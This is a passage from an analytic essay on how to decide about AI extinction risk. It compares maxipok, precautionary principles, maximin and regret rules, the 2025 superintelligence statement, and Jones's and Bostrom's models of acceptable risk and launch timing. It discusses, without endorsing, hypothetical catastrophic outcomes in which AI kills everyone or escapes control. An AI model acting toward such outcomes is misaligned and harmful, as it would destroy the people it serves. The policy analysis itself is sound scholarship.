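| 95% | 1 | 9.5 | B |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | B |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | A |

Maxipok selects A in every row, but A has the higher expected value only if the chance of survival is below 10%. Someone with Yudkowsky's p(doom) of over 95% should choose A. Someone with Bengio's 20% should choose B, which is worth 8 to them, unless A could raise the chance of survival by more than 8 points. p(doom) therefore also affects whether survival should come first at all.

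However, the table assumes that B's improvement is certain to last for the whole future. At an 80% chance of survival, B loses to A if its improvement has less than a one-in-eight chance of lasting and is otherwise worth nothing. If the improvement is certain to work but eventually fades, it would have to last 125 million years in a billion-year future to match A, and no human institution has lasted even a ten-thousandth of that time.

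*Past and future trajectory changes* lists three conditions for an improvement. It must last extremely long, it must not be something that would have happened a bit later anyway, and it must matter morally. A law giving rights to conscious AI systems, for example, would fail the second condition if every plausible society would adopt one within a century.

Some people understandably doubt that any ordinary reform qualifies. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues to longtermists, who give most weight to effects on the far future, that it is extremely hard for anything we do now to predictably affect the world in trillions of years. That is a reason to focus on extinction, which is permanent without anybody having to maintain it.

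MacAskill and Assadi answer that new technology could make other outcomes permanent too. A ruler or a group of countries could have an AI system enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the originals. Settling space could have a similar effect. If distance makes star systems easy to defend, whoever claims one first may keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think some form of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. This is a judgement, but the example requires only a moderate chance that B's improvement becomes permanent.

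If MacAskill and Assadi are wrong, and the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, the goal should be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives, which is still not maxipok. They point out that this goal would not lead to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone would itself be a civilisation of human origin. Few people who say they want humanity to survive would be satisfied with that outcome.

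### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Projects like B would not be a problem for Maxipok if almost no possible futures had intermediate value. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy. It says that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can give it any other value. They consider three arguments for it.

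One argument for maxipok is that any decent civilisation will improve until it is nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested something like this to Beckstead. It could happen because very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on doing good. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People could also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill space with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might understand morality perfectly well but not care about it.

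Another argument is that there is a limit to how good things can get. Hardly anyone would give up a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no wars and very little suffering, for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. This suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible future. Most futures without a catastrophe might then be nearly as good as each other. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If the best future is only a little better than nothing while the worst is unimaginably bad, human survival could be bad on average. That would give people a reason to promote extinction, contrary to the aim of maxipok.

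The remaining argument works only if the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than typical ones. If so, a civilisation that doesn't aim for the best achieves almost nothing by comparison. There's a little evidence for such extremes in human experience. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. The paper takes no position on whether the best uses are that much better.

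Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the others, different groups could divide up the future. If a fifth of the resources went to people who used them perfectly and the rest were wasted, the future would have a fifth of its possible value, rather than nearly all or nearly none of it. Helping the better groups get a slightly larger share would then be worthwhile, even though it prevents no catastrophe. This argument is quite persuasive when there are only a few groups. With millions of groups, the good and bad uses would average out, and no single intervention would change the total much.

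### Judging a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi show that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but Bostrom never said that it couldn't. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers, especially compared with other heuristics the same people might use, rather than as true or false. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter claim, roughly that in the most important decisions any action that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for avoiding catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted this claim even when he generally accepted maxipok.

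He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Most ways of permanently locking in a worse future might leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Such outcomes would then count as existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already be trying to prevent. The world government that makes everything 5% worse would be an unusual case.

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These challenges include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of space and the institutions that govern the world after AGI. Cotton-Barratt thinks their paper gives useful suggestions but doesn't show that people who pursued them would do better than those who followed maxipok. Before abandoning the rule, he would want proof that better options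 exist and practical guidelines for finding them.

I think that is the right standard, but nobody has run the comparison. Maxipok does seem risky in one case that AI makes more likely, when the proposed protection is a powerful institution that would be hard to remove. A worldwide authority with the power to inspect every data centre might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also lock in a worse future. Someone deciding whether to create it should estimate both parts of the formula.

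When many countries have to decide together, a simple rule is easier to agree on than the formula. The United States and China could plausibly agree not to do things that might end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on what would make the future 10% better, and each might see the other's improvement as a loss.

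## Precaution and worst-case rules when probabilities are disputed

Expected value and maxipok both need probabilities, or at least a judgement about which policy lowers the risk. Informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so some people look for a rule that works without agreed numbers. The best known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that all call for protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. Some of these rules demand far more than others.

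### Weak, strong and burden-of-proof versions

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak versions a truism, because people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. Not everybody accepts them, though. In a 1998 poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that we shouldn't take any costly steps until we are sure global warming is really a problem.

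For AI, the weak version of the precautionary principle counters the argument that the danger needs no response because it is unproven. It doesn't determine how large the response should be, and anyone who uses the p × r × L test already accepts this version.

Sunstein defines the strong version of the precautionary principle as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible threat to the environment or to people's health or safety, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The threat has to be only barely plausible scientifically. Advanced AI would easily meet this standard, as would many other things.

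In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and added a rule about the burden of proof. People who want to start an activity should have to show that it is safe, and the public shouldn't have to show that it is dangerous. The burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Normally a company may build an AI system until somebody shows that it is dangerous, but if the burden is reversed, the company must first show that the system is safe.

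How strict this burden is depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that companies would have to prove safety with absolute certainty. Supporters usually mean proof up to some threshold. The burden also gives companies a reason to study safety, which they may prefer not to do if they can sell a product until someone proves it harmful.

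### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a government has to choose between letting companies build superintelligence now and making them wait. As an illustration, building now scores 100 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. Delay scores 60 if AI is safe, because the benefits come later, and −100 if AI is unsafe, because waiting has drawbacks but the country avoids the catastrophe.

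| Choice | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Delay | 60 | −100 | −100 | 40 |

If p is the chance that AI is unsafe, the expected value of building is 100 − 1,100p and the expected value of delay is 60 − 160p. Building has the higher expected value at p = 2% (78 versus 56.8), and delay does at 10% (44 versus −10). The two are equal when p is 40/940, or about 4.3%.

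Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for building and −100 for delay, so the rule selects delay. This result does not depend on p, the chance of catastrophe, so it is the same whether p is 50% or one in a million.

Minimax regret also ignores p. Regret is the difference between a choice's score and the best score available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI is safe, delay scores 60 and building scores 100, so delay has a regret of 40. If AI is unsafe, building scores −1,000 and delay scores −100, so building has a regret of 900. Delay has the smaller maximum regret, so it is again the choice.

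Maximin and minimax regret don't always agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover with or without it, and others think the lake will die either way.

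- The worst outcome of adding iron is −17, if the lake dies and the animals suffer too. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing.
- The largest regret from adding iron is 5, if it makes no difference to the lake. The largest regret from doing nothing is 7, if iron would have saved the lake. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it.

Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and prefers maximin. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. That ought to make it more attractive to people who are optimistic about AI, but in the table the missed benefit would have to be enormous to change the answer, with delay scoring below −800 in the world where AI is safe.

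### Gardiner's conditions

Nobody sensible follows maximin all the time. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that maximin is a reasonable form of precaution only under certain conditions, which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

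- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Hardly anyone would risk being shot for an extra $50.

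AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, for the reasons that make p(doom) so hard to estimate. Sunstein asks how anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But he also thinks people rarely know nothing about a probability. They can usually give a range, and sometimes that is enough to decide. Expected value would favour delay if everyone agreed that p was between 5% and 50%, and building if they agreed on 0.1% to 3%. Maximin is needed only when the range includes the break-even risk of 4.3%. Actual estimates fall on both sides of that figure, with superforecasters at 0.38% and attendees of the 2026 summit at 25%.

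Some economists deny that people ever make choices without probabilities. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a government that delays AI is acting as if p were above 4.3%, even if it claims not to know p. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

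Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, disagreed about whether it is a realistic one. Ball said that nobody had shown in concrete terms how AI would cause extinction. He put his p(doom) at 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, couldn't have explained in advance how it would cause birth defects either.

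Some test of plausibility is clearly necessary. Hopster, who reviews several versions of it, says we shouldn't take precautions against every catastrophe someone can imagine. But people who dismiss a disaster as unrealistic are making a rough estimate of its probability, and maximin was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

The condition about gains is the disputed one. Sunstein thinks AI doesn't meet it, because eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with a disease that AI might help cure in time cares more than "little" about delaying AI.

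Tegmark answers that a ban on superintelligence would give up much less than this. Companies could go on building controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only superintelligence would be delayed, perhaps for 20 years. Ball doubts that a law could separate the two. By about 2030, he expects systems that advance many sciences and reason about law better than any lawyer, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. If the law defined superintelligence carelessly, it would ban those systems too.

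The economist Jonathan Aldred offers another way to meet the condition. He suggests that some outcomes may be so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who holds this view can care a great deal about new medicines and still refuse to risk such an outcome to get them. But taken literally, the view rules out accepting any realistic chance of extinction for any benefit, which is stricter than most people who worry about AI would want.

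Even when AI does meet the condition, maximin may be unnecessary. If delay sacrificed almost nothing, scoring 99 instead of 60 when AI is safe, the break-even risk would fall from 4.3% to about 0.11%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would then justify delay on expected value. The philosopher Greg Bognar similarly argues that treating each outcome as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same results as Gardiner's principle wherever its conditions hold. Critics reply that ignorance about p is no evidence that p is 50%. That's true, but when delay sacrifices this little, any p above 0.11% favours delay.

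### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of maximin in 1975. Economists who share his view say that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. If p is one in a million, building now has an expected value of almost 100 and delay has an expected value of almost 60, yet maximin still favours delay. Sunstein makes the same objection with a choice between two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while the second is certain to turn out either very bad or just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second, which seems absurd.

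Sunstein accepts that this would be absurd if we knew the probabilities. But maximin is meant for cases in which we don't, and in those cases preferring the safer option needn't show any particular attitude to risk. The objection works against someone who appeals to maximin while confident that p is below, say, 0.1%, but much less well against someone who can't tell whether p is 0.1% or 20%.

A decision rule can also give the worst case extra weight without considering it alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends such rules on the basis of aversion to risk rather than to unknown odds. Suppose a government scores each option by giving some weight to its worst outcome and the rest to its expected value. At p = 2%, expected value alone favours building, but a weight of 2.3% on the worst outcome makes building and delay about equal, and any higher weight favours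 delay. A fairly mild aversion to catastrophe is therefore enough to change the decision, unless p is minute.

### If delay can also end in catastrophe

The first table assumes that delay prevents the catastrophe. The next table adds the possibility that a rival country or company ignores the delay and builds an unsafe system in the meantime. It assumes that in this case, without the delay, the country's own AI would have been safe and would have protected it from the rival's.

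| Choice | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Rival builds unsafe AI during the delay | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Delay | 60 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Maximin now produces a tie, so it gives no guidance. Changing delay's worst outcome by one point would break the tie, in favour of delay at −999 or building at −1,001, but nobody could measure such a small difference. Minimax regret now favours building instead of delay. It would favour delay again if the country's own AI were also unsafe in the new scenario, because building would then score −1,000 there too and delay would cause no regret.

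This tie is a small example of Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle. He argued in 2003 that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including regulation and inaction, creates some risk, and a principle that forbids all risky steps therefore forbids every option. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the dangers. They may worry about a new technology, for instance, but forget what could go wrong without it.

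The philosopher Neil Manson made a related argument about catastrophes in particular. According to a student paper by Zhao, Manson argues that a principle of banning any activity that could possibly lead to a catastrophe is self-defeating. A ban could also possibly lead to a catastrophe, so the principle would rule out the ban as well.

One reply is that most forms of the precautionary principle cover only serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel builds this into his version, in which a precaution is acceptable only if the same principle doesn't also recommend against it. If it does, the principle should require better evidence until the conflict disappears. For AI, that means asking whether the evidence that superintelligence would be unsafe is better than the evidence that a rival would build it during a delay. This is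 a sensible question, but it makes the decision depend on likelihood again.

Sunstein himself supports precaution against the very worst outcomes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it:

- people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses;
- politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future;
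- some dangers have no known probability.

In his 2024 paper he suggests that regulators who lack probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. If the worst case is far worse and the loss is modest, they should avoid it. Limiting the principle to catastrophes removes much of the paralysis. A recession caused by a pause in AI development, for example, wouldn't count against the pause the way extinction counts against building AI.

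A similar argument is that ruin differs in kind from losses people can recover from. Resilience's *Why the precautionary principle doesn’t cut both ways* argues that environmental regulation may cause a temporary loss of wealth, whereas the damage it prevents could destroy civilisation. Small risks of ruin also add up when they are repeated. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of extinction, the total chance would be about 18% over 20 generations and 63% over 100.

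This is a good reason not to treat slower growth as equivalent to extinction. But it doesn't break the tie in the table, because the catastrophe is just as permanent if a rival causes it. Expected value can break the tie, but it requires another probability. If there is a 10% chance that the country's own AI is unsafe, delay is better as long as the chance of the rival scenario is below about 5.1%. As with maxipok, people who disagree about what rivals would do will disagree about whether to delay.

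### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that applies a burden-of-proof version of the precautionary principle. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, it gives no probability of extinction, but it proposes a specific measure, which the 2023 statement did not.

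*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signers, along with five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The signers also included people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed too, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The number of signers later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

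The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present pace of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want some regulation and still want the United States to develop it first.

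The signers didn't all read the sentence the same way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Who is right depends largely on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions.

Ball objects that nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under tight restrictions. If the law bans development, only a specially approved group could do that work, and Ball thinks such a monopoly could itself be dangerous. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever", because his worry was the "until proven safe" part. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed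 the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

Others think the scientific condition is impossible to meet. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* cites Yampolskiy's argument that the problem of controlling superintelligence has no solution. If that is right, the prohibition would be permanent, though people who accept the argument would presumably welcome that. Public support could also be an obstacle. A reader commenting on one signer's blog asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, given that people panicked about everything from the printing press to mobile phones.

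The signer was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He agrees that no one can strictly prove a superintelligence safe, but the statement requires only consensus, and scientists agree that many medicines are safe enough without having proved it. He also interprets the prohibition as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Researchers could then still study weaker systems, which would answer much of Ball's objection. It would remain doubtful whether tests on those systems could convince anyone that a far stronger one is safe.

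Consensus may be a long way off. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. If a "broad" consensus has to include people like the concerned group, the prohibition could last for decades even if the sceptics are right. At present, the same disagreement leaves companies free to build systems that may be as dangerous as the concerned group fears. As long as neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Tegmark wants companies to make the case for safety, while Ball says that there is "a high burden of proof" on anyone who proposes a new system of regulation.

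The burden is harder to argue about because the statement doesn't set a level of risk that counts as safe. Mowshowitz wants the chance of everyone dying to be "very low" before anyone goes ahead, but he doesn't ask for zero or give a number. A developer could therefore show that the risk was 1%, or one in 10,000, and still not know whether it had met the condition.

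## How much extinction risk growth and longer lives could justify

One way to decide how much risk is acceptable is to ask what people would get in return. A patient might accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation that cures a fatal disease, but refuse the same risk to have straighter teeth. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* whether the gains from building AI could be worth a risk of extinction.

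### A gamble on growth

In Jones's model, AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, so incomes double about every seven years instead of every 35. Switching it on also carries a one-time risk that everybody dies. Society should take the gamble if

(1 − δ) × value with AI > value without AI

where δ is the risk of extinction and "value" is the well-being of everyone alive now and later, with later years counting for less. The two sides are equal when δ reaches the break-even risk:

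break-even risk = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI)

The break-even risk is 50% if the future with AI is worth twice as much as the future without it, but just under 5% if it is worth only 5% more. The break-even risk therefore depends on how much better off people would be if they were far richer.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. How quickly its value falls is the curvature of utility, where utility is a number for how well off someone is. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to you after your income doubles. With a "risk aversion" of 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3 it is worth an eighth. (The name makes sense because people who gain little from extra money have little reason to gamble what they already have.)

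The table applies this to one year of life. On a scale where being dead counts as zero, Jones starts at 6 because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

| Consumption | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
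| Unlimited | No upper limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Jones counts each future year about 2% less than the one before, half for a preference for the present and half for the chance of dying. The total value of life over all future years is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the break-even extinction risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

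Jones also considers a singularity, in which growth accelerates so much that consumption becomes infinite. If this happened immediately, the future would be worth 350, and the break-even risk would rise only to 7.1%, because growth of 10% a year already provides most of the value that higher consumption can add.

| | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
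| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature assumes more curvature. (In later slides, Jones summarises the results for growth alone as "2% or less" for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, which fits only the lower row.)

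The 33% figure comes from a simpler version of the model in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable to them relative to further consumption. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% growth rate is ten times the 1% risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has faced a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

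If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is five times a year's consumption. Americans are already at six, so they should never switch the AI on. Doubling the annual risk therefore takes someone with logarithmic utility from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

Two people who agree that AI would bring 10% growth and a 10% chance of extinction can still disagree about whether to build it. Someone with logarithmic utility should favor building it, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 should oppose it. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poor people gain more from extra income than rich people, so they may reasonably accept a greater risk.

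### Why health changes the answer

An AI capable of such growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Extra consumption makes each year of life slightly better, and there is a limit to how good a year can get. Better health adds years that are about as good as the others. With the death rate halved and growth still at 2%, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 26%, so health accounts for nearly all of the 29%.

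Jones says that health gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same loss. If AI reduces a person's risk of dying of cancer by more than it increases their risk of dying because of AI, they are more likely to stay alive.

People who care more about distant generations would accept less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also lengthens lives. With a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future much less lowers Jones's break-even risk for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. In a simpler example with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, which would justify a 50% risk of extinction.

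These results assume that people would never get the longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate 20 years later than AI would, the extinction risk that could be justified in Jones's main example falls from 29% to about 12%.

### Houlden's extension

Society could also wait and switch on a safer AI later. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added this option to Jones's simpler version and assumed that growth continues at 2% a year when the AI is off, rather than stopping as Jones had assumed. With these changes, for someone with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run an AI that brings 10% growth falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to 14%. People with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 should never switch it on.

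Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth. In the best case the pause made the future 3.27% more valuable, but in most cases it made the future around 0.4% less valuable because it delayed the growth.

Houlden's original table suggested that a longer pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and people either discounted the future very little or had utility with little curvature. He added a correction in August 2025 because his code had settled on the best option near its starting point and missed better ones further away. New code found worthwhile pauses where the original had not, so the published table understates the case for waiting.

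### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a more radical case for accepting risk. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work counted everyone who might ever live, so even a small gain in safety justified almost any delay.

People now alive have no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too unless something changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to heart surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. The heart patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and if it succeeds, they could live for many more years in better health.

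The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a young adult. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

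Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the same formula as Jones's, with years of life in place of well-being.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that people would have 1,400 years left to live. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that people value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. If they discount future years at 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%.

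### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting means that some people die of ordinary causes before superintelligence can save them. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where:

- t is the wait in years, or zero if the formula gives a negative number;
- p is the chance of catastrophe if AI were launched today;
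- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance;
- m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, 1 in 40;
- m₁ is the death rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400.

The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
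| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

(The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%.)

The wait before launch is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress favours an early launch unless the risk is extreme, because waiting achieves little. With very fast progress, the wait is short because the safety work is soon done.

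If the extinction risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die in that year who would have lived to benefit from an earlier launch. The 19% threshold follows from the assumptions, though most people would be horrified by a launch at that level of risk.

One of those assumptions makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom uses the same death rate at every age, so an average of 40 remaining years requires 2.5% of people to die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are decades younger than the ages at which people usually die. With a rate of 0.8%, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the true launch point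 would be somewhat higher, but someone starting from a 20% risk would still wait several years instead of eight months.

The next table shows how Bostrom's refinements change the wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Wait if risk today is 20% | Wait if risk today is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
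| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life matters less than the last | About 1 year | About 8.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries people stand to gain. A better quality of life favours launching sooner. The last row reflects that few people would bet their remaining years on a coin flip to double them. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics.

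Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. This favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old and the sick can't wait long, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. One objection is that the young should count for more, because someone who has had 70 good years has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, old people often value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

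### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Before the system exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself under restrictions and use its abilities in their research. He then expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for another year or so, and diminishing returns after that.

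If that is right, a month's delay reduces the risk most if it comes just after the system is ready. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests can make the pause more useful. In one version, decision-makers don't know whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at the time. A few tests can identify a terrible system, although they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance.

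A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people alive today could still expect to live to see it.

He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, exempt military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because such a pause ends by itself when they catch up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

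The plan has a serious weakness, because a company would have to hold back a finished system when it was most valuable and rivals were close behind. If nobody managed to pause, the rush to build the system would have used up time for safety work without the testing period meant to make up for it. Bostrom accepts that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

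### The people the calculation leaves out

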